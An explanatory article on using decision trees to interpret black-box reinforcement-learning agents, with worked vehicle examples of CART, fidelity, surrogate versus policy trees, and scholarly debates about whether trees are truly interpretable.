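# Decision trees as a way to interpret black-box agents

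## What is a decision tree, and how can one stand in for a black-box agent?

A decision tree is a predictive model made of a branching series of tests. Each test checks something simple about the input, such as whether a distance is under 20 metres, and the result determines the next test, until the series ends in a prediction. Banks can fit such a tree to past loans to predict who will repay. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use trees to describe the behaviour of an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, when nobody can follow how it makes decisions. They record what the agent does in many situations, fit a tree to the record, and then study the tree in place of the agent.

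The need for such stand-ins comes largely from deep reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a neural network to act by rewarding it for good results. The trained network turns numbers describing a situation into an action through a long chain of arithmetic, which rarely yields anything a person would accept as a reason when inspected. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, describe such agents as effectively black boxes, because an observer can see their inputs and outputs but cannot see or follow their workings. They also report that people often hail trees as "the gold standard of interpretability". This reputation accounts for much of the interest in tree models of agents.

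### Agents, states and policies

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines it. At each time step, an agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and selects an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a number called the reward. Many tasks fall into episodes, such as single games or trips, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. (Some tasks discount later rewards, so they count for less.) Suppose a designer awards a vehicle one point per metre of progress and deducts 100 points for a collision. A 300-metre trip that ends in a crash then has a return of 200.

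A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Some policies are random and instead map each state to a probability for every action. A page of instructions is a policy, and so is a trained network, even though nobody wrote its rule down.

The formal model of this setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a function giving the reward. "Markov" means that the present state and action must contain all the information from the past that helps predict what happens next. A vehicle's distance to an obstacle is not enough by itself, because the distance one second from now also depends on speed. Distance, speed and the condition of the road may be enough if the obstacle is stationary, but if it is another car, the state must also include that car's speed.

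### Tests, leaves and boxes

For example, a vehicle's state might have three features: the distance to the nearest obstacle, *d*, in metres; its speed, *v*, in metres per second; and whether the road is wet or dry. The vehicle can take three actions, and the following tree gives its policy.

```
Is d under 20?
├── yes: Is v at least 5?
│        ├── yes: BRAKE           (leaf 1)
│        └── no:  COAST           (leaf 2)
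└── no:  Is v under 15?
         ├── yes: ACCELERATE      (leaf 3)
         └── no:  Is the road wet?
                  ├── yes: BRAKE  (leaf 4)
                  └── no:  COAST  (leaf 5)
```

The end points of the tree are called leaves, and each leaf gives one prediction for all the states that reach it. The sequence of tests from the top of the tree to a leaf is called a path. For example, a vehicle might be 35 metres from an obstacle, moving at 18 m/s on a wet road. The distance is not under 20 metres, so the state goes down the lower branch. The speed is not under 15 m/s, so the next test is about the road. The road is wet, so the state reaches leaf 4, where the action is to brake. This path uses three of the tree's four tests and skips the one that checks whether the speed is at least 5 m/s.

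Every state ends at exactly one leaf, so the five leaves divide the set of possible states into five regions. Leaf 1 covers all states with a distance under 20 and a speed of 5 or more, which form a rectangle on a chart of distance against speed. Leaves 4 and 5 occupy the same rectangle on that chart, and only the third feature, the road, separates them. *Decision Trees*, a university lecture from JMU, calls a tree and a partition of the feature space the same object. The regions are boxes when each test uses a single feature, because each test then cuts straight across one axis.

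*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes "oblique" trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For instance, the vehicle could brake whenever it is less than two seconds from the obstacle at its current speed, which means testing whether *d* − 2*v* is below zero. The boundary for this test is a slanted line. A tree with single-feature tests can only approximate that line with a staircase, and a closer approximation takes more steps.

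The tree's prediction is constant within each box and jumps at the edge. At 10 m/s, the example vehicle brakes when the obstacle is 19.9 metres away and accelerates when it is 20.1 metres away. The tree describes this vehicle exactly because the tree is its policy. If the same kind of tree were fitted to an agent that eases off gradually, it would predict an abrupt change where the agent's behaviour changes smoothly.

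### How CART grows a tree

When the agent is a black box, the tree is learned from data, most commonly with CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. CART starts with all the recorded samples in one group. It tries splitting the group in two at each useful threshold of each feature, and scores each split by how well it separates the actions. It keeps the best split and repeats the search inside each new group. It stops splitting a group when all its samples have the same action, when it has too few samples, or when the tree reaches a depth limit.

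The score rests on a measure of how mixed a group is. For discrete actions this is usually the Gini impurity. If *p*ₐ is the share of samples in the group with action *a*, then

$$I = \sum_a p_a(1-p_a).$$

A group's Gini impurity is the probability that two samples drawn from it at random, with replacement, have different actions. A group with only one action has impurity 0, and an even mixture of two actions has impurity 0.5. CART scores a split by averaging the impurities of the two new groups, weighted by number of samples, and chooses the split with the lowest score.

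Suppose an observer has recorded the example vehicle ten times, always on a wet road:

| Distance (m) | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 31 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Action | brake | brake | brake | brake | accelerate | accelerate | brake | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate |

There are five samples of each action, so the starting impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A threshold of 20 metres, halfway between 16 and 24, puts four braking samples on one side, with impurity 0. The other side has one braking sample and five accelerating ones, with impurity 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) ≈ 0.278. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.167. A threshold of 26 metres gives 0.32, and the best test on speed gives 0.375, so CART chooses 20 metres. It then splits the mixed group of six at a speed of 15,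 which separates the braking sample from the five accelerating ones and reduces the impurity of both groups to 0.

The resulting tree has three leaves and classifies all ten samples correctly, and both of its thresholds match the vehicle's real policy. But it would still get some of the vehicle's actions wrong. No leaf predicts coasting because the observer never saw the vehicle coast, and CART couldn't learn a test for road condition because all the samples came from wet roads.

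When a leaf contains several actions, it normally predicts the most common one. For continuous actions, such as an exact steering angle, CART replaces Gini impurity with the variance, and the leaf predicts the average. Gini impurity treats every disagreement as equally bad, but for a driver, confusing hard braking with gentle braking matters less than confusing it with full acceleration. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) therefore weight each pair of actions by the distance between them. They show that Gini impurity is the special case where any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart.

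CART is greedy, meaning it picks the best split now without checking what later splits could achieve. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general (the problem is NP-complete), and greedy methods cannot guarantee it, according to *Decision Trees*, the guide to the scikit-learn software library. Greedy methods can struggle when an action depends on exactly one of two conditions being true. Suppose an agent brakes if the obstacle is near or the road is wet, but not if both are true, and the record covers the four combinations evenly. Splitting on either condition leaves each half evenly mixed, so neither test lowers the impurity, although the two together predict the agent perfectly. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising tree policies, states that greedy trees can perform arbitrarily poorly in some cases. Exact algorithms have become more practical as computers have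 improved, according to *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025), but most trees fitted to agents still come from greedy methods.

### A tree that imitates an agent and a tree that is one

The three-leaf tree above is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box so that people can read it instead. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) allows this substitution only if the surrogate is similar enough to the original. The usual measure is fidelity, which is how often the two give the same output on a stated set of states. Fidelity depends on which states are in the set. The three-leaf tree has a fidelity of 100% on its ten wet-road samples, but it would score zero on a set of fast, distant, dry-road states, because it brakes in all of them and the vehicle coasts.

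Fidelity can also vary from leaf to leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's prediction. If leaf 4 predicts braking and the agent braked in 95 of the 100 recorded states that reach it, the fidelity there is about 0.95, whatever the tree's average fidelity.

A tree can also be the agent's policy itself, with no network behind it, as in the five-leaf vehicle. Fidelity is then not a concern, because the tree isn't imitating another policy, and its return measures how well it drives. *SPOT* favours this approach for high-stakes uses because explanations added afterwards to an opaque policy can be incomplete or misleading. Finding a good tree is hard, though, because the number of possible trees grows rapidly with depth. In Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers, 17 works fit a tree as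 a surrogate for an opaque policy, and 10 learn a tree as the policy itself (or as an estimate of how much return each action will bring, from which a policy follows).

A tree trained to describe an agent can also replace it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained trees to imitate neural networks, then let the trees act and scored them by the reward they collected. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with the same conversion, then prunes the trees to make them easier to read. Once a tree replaces the network, any differences between the two are part of the new agent's behavior rather than errors in describing the old one, and some may be improvements.

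### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate covers the agent's whole range of states, and a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one state that somebody wants explained. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a statement of the design problem that fits both. In slightly simplified notation, the task is to choose the model *g* that minimises

$$\text{error}(g; U) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g),$$

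where *U* is the set of states on which the surrogate has to match the black box, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts against it. For a tree, complexity might be its depth or its number of leaves. A global surrogate takes *U* to be everything the agent might meet. Shrinking *U* to a neighbourhood makes it much easier to keep both terms small.

The vehicle's policy is easier to imitate over a small range of states. Around the earlier state, 35 metres from the obstacle at 18 m/s on a wet road, a tree with the single test "is the road wet?" matches the policy perfectly for distances between 30 and 40 metres and speeds between 16 and 20 m/s. Outside that range the tree can be wrong. For a vehicle 10 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s on a dry road, it predicts coasting, but the real policy brakes. A global surrogate, by contrast, may miss distinctions between patterns of behaviour when it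 is kept small enough to read, particularly patterns that occur in few of the recorded states.

Local methods also usually require querying the agent on invented states. LIME, the best-known local method, generates altered copies of the state being explained and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs on those copies. A global tree can instead be built from a log of the agent's past behaviour.

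### What the observer needs

Bewley and Lawry consider an observer who has only the log, which records states, actions and rewards in the order they occurred. The observer cannot see inside the agent or its environment, and does not know how the agent was made, which could be by reinforcement learning or hand-written code. A tree that only predicts actions does not need the rewards or the order, but Bewley and Lawry's method uses both to model more than the next action.

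Explaining an agent with a decision tree also relies heavily on the assumption that each feature of the state has a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity. The test "Is *d* under 20?" explains something because *d* is a distance. If the agent's input is a camera image, a test on the brightness of pixel 4,071 is just as easy to follow but tells the reader almost nothing. Somebody first has to convert the image into meaningful features. Saulières describes a method by Sieusahai and Guzdial that extracts the characters and objects from a game's screen, with their coordinates, and fits the tree to those.

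Meaningful features can still be the wrong ones. Bewley and colleagues fitted trees to the behaviour of simulated vehicles under hand-written traffic controllers. One controller used six features, including the distance to the next junction. When the researchers offered the fitting procedure 308 candidate features that included those six, lightly pruned trees came within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy of a tree given only the right six. They also tried using only the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, a set that might look sensible to someone without knowledge of the domain but contained nothing about junctions. The resulting tree was less accurate, and it performed very badly when the researchers used it to control a vehicle.

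The recorded state may also leave out the agent's internal state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent as generally keeping an internal state, which it updates after each observation, and treats the case where the observation reveals everything as a simplification. Suppose the vehicle always waits three seconds after an emergency stop before it moves off. The log would then contain different actions for the same distance, speed and road conditions. A tree built on those three features could not separate these cases. Its leaf could only give the frequency of each action, so the vehicle would look random even though it was following a strict rule.

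## Why are decision trees called the gold standard of interpretability?

Bewley and Lawry write that people often hail decision trees as the gold standard of interpretability, and they cite *NBDT* by Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), a paper about image recognition. Wan and colleagues mention this once, in their review of earlier work, where they write that trees were "the gold standard for interpretability" before deep learning succeeded. They give no evidence or reference for the remark.

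Their own trees also differ from the ones that earned decision trees a reputation for interpretability. Wan and colleagues replace the last layer of an image-recognition network with a tree. The rest of the network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, and each node of the tree compares weighted sums of those numbers. The researchers name the nodes afterwards by looking up what the classes below them have in common, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one such tree came within 0.63 percentage points of the original network's accuracy, but a person could not carry out any of its tests by hand.

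The view that trees are highly interpretable is older than the phrase "gold standard". In an essay on two cultures of statistical modelling, Breiman (2001), one of the inventors of CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. To support the B, he cited error rates such as those on a letter-recognition task, where a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest misclassified 3.4%.

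Breiman supported the A+ with a story. In the late 1970s he fitted a large tree to Colorado court records to find out why criminal cases took so long, and explained it to a group of judges. One split separated District N, which had longer delays than the other districts. He did not comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." That judge had clearly understood the split, but we don't know whether the judges could follow the rest of the tree, or whether they would have learned as much from a plain table of delays by district.

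In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik used trees to explain neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They wanted the trees to be comprehensible but found this "problematic to measure", so they counted the internal nodes and the symbols in the tests instead. On a task of finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, their trees averaged 10 internal nodes and 36 symbols, while those from a conventional algorithm had 155 of each. These counts rank trees against one another, but they measure comprehensibility only if fewer symbols make a tree easier to understand. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) also quantifies interpretability by depth and number of nodes. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) instead grades trees 4 out of 5, on the grounds that their structure reflects human decision-making and that rules are easy to extract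 from them.

### Five claims behind the reputation

People who praise trees have several different advantages in mind, and each holds under its own conditions.

**Each decision uses few tests.** In a balanced tree, every extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one state goes through only ten of them. The longest path in a very lopsided tree of the same size could include all 1,023.

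**Each test in an ordinary decision tree checks one feature.** A reader can answer "Is the road wet?" without arithmetic. Oblique trees and those by Wan and colleagues are exceptions. So are Craven and Shavlik's trees, whose tests can check whether, for example, at least two of three conditions hold.

**A reader can see the whole model if the tree is small.** The example vehicle's policy fits in a nine-line diagram. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), which develops tree policies for deciding which patients get ventilators, gives being able to see the whole model as a reason why smaller trees are easier to understand.

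**Paths are rules.** *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes every path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a human-readable rule. For example, the path to leaf 4 of the vehicle's tree becomes "if the distance is at least 20, the speed is at least 15 and the road is wet, brake". *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) compares trees with models made of separately written rules. Two such rules can apply to the same case and disagree, so the model needs a voting scheme to choose between them. Exactly one of a tree's rules applies to each case, because the tree's regions do not overlap.

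**Trees show effects that importance scores miss.** An importance score is a single number for how much a feature matters to a model overall. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a tree to a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if they had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may also have helped them reduce their diabetes risk. None of these diagnoses ranked among the forest's 40 highest importance scores, which don't measure effects within subgroups. For instance, the correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

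Younger patients typically have a lower risk, but among people under 48 with high cholesterol, the same model predicted a higher risk for the younger ones. A single score for age cannot express this reversal. Bastani and colleagues note that rule lists, which try a series of rules in order until one applies, can capture such effects as well as trees can. However, they object that comparing the first rule with the sixth requires reasoning about the four in between.

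### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, and the claims above support some of them better than others.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that for trees this could mean either that the whole model is small, such as a tree that fits on a page, or that a single prediction takes little work, for which short paths are enough. These can differ because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of its paths.

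*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Single-feature tests and readable rules support this kind of transparency, as long as the features mean something to the reader.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about the learning procedure. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. None of the five claims is about this, and CART is not especially transparent in this sense. Its steps are easy to describe, but Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error rate. A reader might therefore draw different lessons depending on which data were removed.

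The claim about importance scores doesn't fit any of the three. It is closer to what Lipton calls informativeness, one of the reasons people want interpretability.

A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three senses as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, under which a small tree that tests single pixels is simulatable but not decomposable.

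Current work usually keeps trees simulatable by restricting their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits tree depth for this purpose, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) uses "interpretable" for trees with limited features, nodes and depth. These limits matter because Lipton denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable. He argues that a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

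A small neural network can be easier to understand as a whole than a large decision tree, even though a single decision is easier to follow in the tree. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs has 12 connections, so a person with a calculator could work out its output in a few minutes. A full tree with 20 levels has 1,048,575 tests, too many for anyone to take in. But a single prediction from that tree needs only 20 comparisons, each with a plain meaning if the features have one, whereas the network's hidden units may have no meaning that anyone can state.

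Lipton also separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. A surrogate tree may be perfectly transparent as a model, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the agent. Lipton argues that transparency can be shown directly, while anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets that objective.

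### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models they can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She thinks interpretability depends on the domain, so she gives no general definition of it. Usually it means restricting a model's form so that the model is useful to someone or respects what experts know. For structured data she often favours sparse models, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once.

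Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the features are meaningful. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it led them to errors in the data and false assumptions.

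She also argues that a surrogate cannot be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which tenth. Two models can also agree closely on outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

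Her argument therefore supports using trees as policies and counts against using them as surrogates. She recommends models like the five-leaf tree that drives the example vehicle, but distrusts explanations like the three-leaf tree fitted to ten records of the vehicle's behaviour.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also disputes Breiman's B for prediction. She says the grade applies to CART's greedy trees, and that newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes. She expects such trees to exist because many different models usually predict about equally well on noisy data, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

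Rudin accepts that this reasoning may not apply to problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where neural networks dominate. Imitating an agent can also be free of noise, if the agent always takes the same action in the same state and the log records the full state. In that case, the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect that a small tree will match the agent.

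### Marques-Silva's charge that it is a myth

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, lists "intrinsic interpretability" as the first myth of explainable AI. Since interpretability has no rigorous definition, he equates it with explanations that are succinct and irreducible, meaning that removing any condition would lose the guarantee of the prediction. People usually explain a tree's prediction by the conditions along its path, but he and his colleagues have proved that a path can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. He concludes that trees should not be used as explanations and that they need to be explained themselves. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, makes the same argument under the heading "The Misconception of Interpretability".

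He concedes that redundancy doesn't make an explanation incorrect, and that some people may not mind it in a small tree. But he argues that anyone who accepts redundancy could equally accept a list of all the features as an explanation. This goes too far, because a path with one unnecessary condition out of four is much more useful than a list of forty features. His more practical worry is that the extra condition draws attention to a feature the prediction did not need.

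Marques-Silva directs this criticism partly at Rudin, but they judge different things. Rudin asks whether a person can understand the model, while Marques-Silva asks whether the explanation read from it for a single prediction is as short as possible. A small tree can be understandable and still have paths that make explanations longer than necessary. Both argue from the limit on how many things people can hold in mind, Rudin for sparse models and Marques-Silva against redundant paths.

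### What logic can settle

That limit is a fact about people, so a proof about trees cannot establish how it affects a reader. Part of each of the five claims follows from the structure of an ordinary tree, but only tests on readers can settle the rest.

| Claim | What the structure guarantees | What needs tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests per decision | The exact number of tests on each path | How many tests a person can follow without mistakes |
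| One feature per test | No test combines features | Whether readers understand each feature as its designer meant it |
| The whole model is visible | The number of nodes in the diagram | The size at which readers lose track |
| Paths are rules | Exactly one rule applies, and its conditions guarantee the tree's prediction | Whether readers draw correct conclusions from the rule |
| Conditional effects are visible | A tree can represent an effect that reverses between groups | Whether readers notice the reversal |

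Calling decision trees the "gold standard" also implies that people understand them better than the alternatives, not just that they are easy to read. Counting nodes cannot show this, because a node in a tree, a line in a rule list and a weight in a linear model are different units. Testing it requires experiments that ask people the same questions about different kinds of model, as Bastani and colleagues did with 46 graduate students.

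## What does the hierarchy let a reader take apart?

Bewley and Lawry attribute trees' reputation for interpretability to their hierarchical structure, which they say allows a tree's global behaviour to be analysed as "the concatenation of local effects, without higher-order interaction". They do not define interaction, and the claim holds only if the word means interaction between the tree's regions, since its features usually do interact.

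### One leaf at a time

The output of any tree is a sum with one term per leaf:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \, \mathbf{1}[x \in R_m].$$

Here *x* is the state, *M* is the number of leaves, *R*ₘ is the region of leaf *m*, and *c*ₘ is the constant that the leaf predicts. The indicator **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each discrete action has its own sum of this form, in which *c*ₘ is 1 for the leaves that predict that action and 0 for the rest. The example vehicle therefore has separate functions for braking, coasting and accelerating.

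The regions cover every state and never overlap, so exactly one indicator equals 1. For a vehicle 35 metres from an obstacle at 18 m/s on a wet road, the terms for leaves 1, 2, 3 and 5 are zero, and leaf 4 alone determines the action. If the designers switch leaf 5 from coasting to braking, the vehicle acts differently only when it is moving fast on a dry road, far from an obstacle. In a linear model, changing one weight alters the output for almost every input.

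People can also check a tree leaf by leaf. To confirm that the vehicle never accelerates within 20 metres of an obstacle, they only need to look at leaves 1 and 2. To find how often it would brake across a set of states, they can add the share of states in leaf 1 to the share in leaf 4 without counting any state twice.

Changing a test higher in the tree affects more regions. All five regions have an edge at 20 metres, so raising that threshold to 25 changes all of them. Between 20 and 25 metres, slow vehicles would switch from accelerating to coasting, those between 5 and 15 m/s from accelerating to braking, and fast vehicles on dry roads from coasting to braking.

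### Sums of trees

An ensemble, such as a random forest, adds the outputs of many trees or takes a vote among them. In an ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each, every state reaches one leaf in each tree, so 100 leaves contribute to every output. Nobody can tell how a single leaf affects the final prediction without knowing what the other 99 trees contribute. There are up to 8¹⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of leaves.

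*On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves a bound of the same form. If an ensemble has ℓ trees with at most *s* tests each, a single tree with at most (*s* + 1)^ℓ − 1 tests can classify the same data the same way. A simple way to build such a tree is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For 100 trees with 7 tests each, the bound is 8¹⁰⁰ − 1.

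Most of those combinations can never occur, because the boxes do not overlap. If the 700 tests were spread evenly over three numerical features, their thresholds would cut the space into at most about 13 million cells, which is far below the bound but still too many to read. The same paper proves that an ensemble can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree, so some of this growth is unavoidable. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that turns a forest into the smallest tree that makes exactly the same decisions. The resulting trees contained many regions that reproduced the forest's behaviour without helping to classify the data.

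*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares trees and ensembles by how quickly the time needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. Finding the fewest features that would have to change to alter a prediction takes polynomial time for a single tree, but is NP-complete for an ensemble, even when every tree in it is tiny. Four of the paper's five questions can be answered in polynomial time for a single tree. The fifth, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, is NP-complete even for a single tree.

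The difficulty comes mostly from the number of trees. With *k* trees of *m* leaves, the algorithms for those four questions take time proportional to *m*ᵏ, so a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones. These results describe how hard the questions are for a computer, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish this "computational interpretability" from human understanding. A program can answer such questions about a tree with 10,000 leaves, which is too large for a person to read comfortably.

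### Features still interact

In statistics, two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Functional ANOVA makes this precise by splitting a function into components: a constant and an effect for each feature, each pair, each group of three, and so on. According to *SAILS* (2026), two features interact exactly when some component containing both is not zero.

The example vehicle's braking function has a three-way interaction. Let *N* be 1 when the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres, *M* be 1 when the speed is at least 5 m/s, *F* be 1 when it is at least 15 m/s, and *W* be 1 when the road is wet. Each is 0 otherwise. Leaves 1 and 4 are the two that brake, so

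$$B = NM + (1-N)FW = NM + FW - NFW.$$

The last term multiplies distance, speed and wetness together. One can confirm that this interaction is real, and not just a product of how the formula is written, by comparing the eight combinations of obstacle distance (10 or 30 metres), speed (10 or 20 m/s) and road surface (dry or wet). In this table, 1 means the vehicle brakes.

| Distance and speed | Dry | Wet | Effect of wetness |
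|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 10 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 m, 20 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 m, 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m, 20 m/s | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 10 metres, the extra speed doesn't change the effect of wetness. At 30 metres, it raises the effect from 0 to 1. The difference between those two changes is the third-order difference, which is 0 − 1 = −1. If braking were a sum of functions of at most two features each, the third-order difference would have to be 0, because every such function ignores one of the three features and cancels out when that feature changes. (*SAILS* also gives a test based on derivatives, but a tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so comparing states is the natural substitute.)

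Splitting the function by feature is possible, but it makes each decision harder to read. Suppose the eight states are equally likely. Let *n* be +1 for the near obstacle and −1 for the far one, *s* be +1 for 20 m/s and −1 for 10 m/s, and *w* be +1 for wet and −1 for dry. The functional ANOVA of the braking function is then

$$B = \tfrac{1}{8}\left(5 + 3n + s + w - ns - nw + sw - nsw\right).$$

All eight terms contribute to every decision, whereas the sum over leaves has only one active term. The numbers would also change if some states were more common than others.

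Some models are easier to interpret when divided by feature than by region. In *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) convert ensembles of shallow trees exactly into functional ANOVA form. They assign each leaf to the set of features tested on its path, so a leaf like the vehicle's leaf 4 starts as part of a three-way interaction. They then move any part of an interaction that depends on only some of its features to the term for those features. The depth of the trees limits how many features can interact. One hundred trees that each make a single test on one of three features reduce to three graphs with one curve each, which may be easier to understand than one deep tree. Yang and colleagues stop at a depth of 3 because interactions among four or more features become hard to compute and display.

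### What the order of the tests adds

The sum over leaves represents a tree as an unordered set of boxes, but the diagram also orders the tests, so people can read it from coarse to fine. After one test, a reader of the vehicle's tree knows whether the obstacle is near or far. If it is near, the vehicle never accelerates, so a reader who only wants to know whether it might accelerate can stop there.

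The order also lets leaves share conditions. Leaves 3, 4 and 5 all require a distance of at least 20 metres, and this condition appears only once in the tree. The policy has 12 conditions when written as five separate rules, but the tree has only four tests. The difference grows with the size of the tree, because more leaves share the tests near the top.

### What the order hides

The same policy can have several trees. This one begins with speed instead of distance:

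```
Is v under 15?
├── yes: Is d under 20?
│        ├── yes: Is v at least 5?
│        │        ├── yes: BRAKE
│        │        └── no:  COAST
│        └── no:  ACCELERATE
└── no:  Is d under 20?
         ├── yes: BRAKE
         └── no:  Is the road wet?
                  ├── yes: BRAKE
                  └── no:  COAST
```

This version gives the same action as the original in every state. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. But this version has one more test and one more leaf, and the distance test appears twice. Someone who raised one copy of the threshold to 25 metres and overlooked the other would create a policy in which "near" means a different distance for fast and slow vehicles.

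Repeated tests can also hide a simple pattern. Suppose a tree predicts that a vehicle needs 20 metres to stop at low speed and 50 at high speed, and that a wet road adds 10 metres in both cases. The two effects don't interact, but a tree that tests speed first has to test wetness on both branches, which produces four leaves of 20, 30, 50 and 60 metres. The reader has to compare all four to see that wetness has the same effect at both speeds.

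The test at the top of a tree is also not necessarily the most important one. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a function that is true only when two conditions both hold. For example, at long distance the vehicle brakes only if it is fast and the road is wet. If the four combinations are equally common, the starting Gini impurity is 0.375. Testing speed first lowers it by 0.125, and then testing the road lowers it by another 0.25. Gini importance, a common score, adds up the reductions from each feature's tests, so the road appears twice as important as speed. If the tree tests the road first, the function is the same but speed appears twice as important, so the lower test gets the higher score in both trees.

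In a larger example, McTavish and colleagues used a function that is true only when ten conditions all hold, and added two irrelevant features. Each feature's importance varied widely between the three equivalent trees they fitted, and some relevant features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

Equivalent trees are common in practice. McTavish and colleagues listed all the near-optimal trees of depth 3 or less for several datasets. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, they found an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 distinct functions. Much of the excess came from trees whose last test led to the same prediction on both sides, but removing those still left 3,913 trees.

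McTavish and colleagues drop the order of the tests. They write each leaf that predicts "yes" as a list of conditions that must all hold, join the lists with "or", and simplify the result with a standard algorithm from logic. They do the same for the leaves that predict "no". Two trees have the same simplified form exactly when they are equivalent. The form also helps when information is missing. If the distance sensor fails on a fast vehicle on a wet road, someone following the original tree cannot get past the first test, even though the vehicle brakes at any distance. When McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the feature values at random, the simplified form gave definite predictions for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's path did. However, unordered rules can no longer be read from coarse to fine.

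### Why small changes in the data alter the tree

CART chooses each test by comparing impurity scores, so a few records can decide between two tests that score almost equally. Suppose a log has 100 records of distant vehicles, 25 for each combination of slow or fast and dry or wet, and the only recorded outcome is whether the vehicle braked. Splitting on speed or on the road gives the same impurity, 0.25. If one slow, wet record is missing, the road scores 0.247 and speed 0.253, so CART puts the road test at the top of the tree. If one fast, dry record is missing instead, it puts the speed test there.

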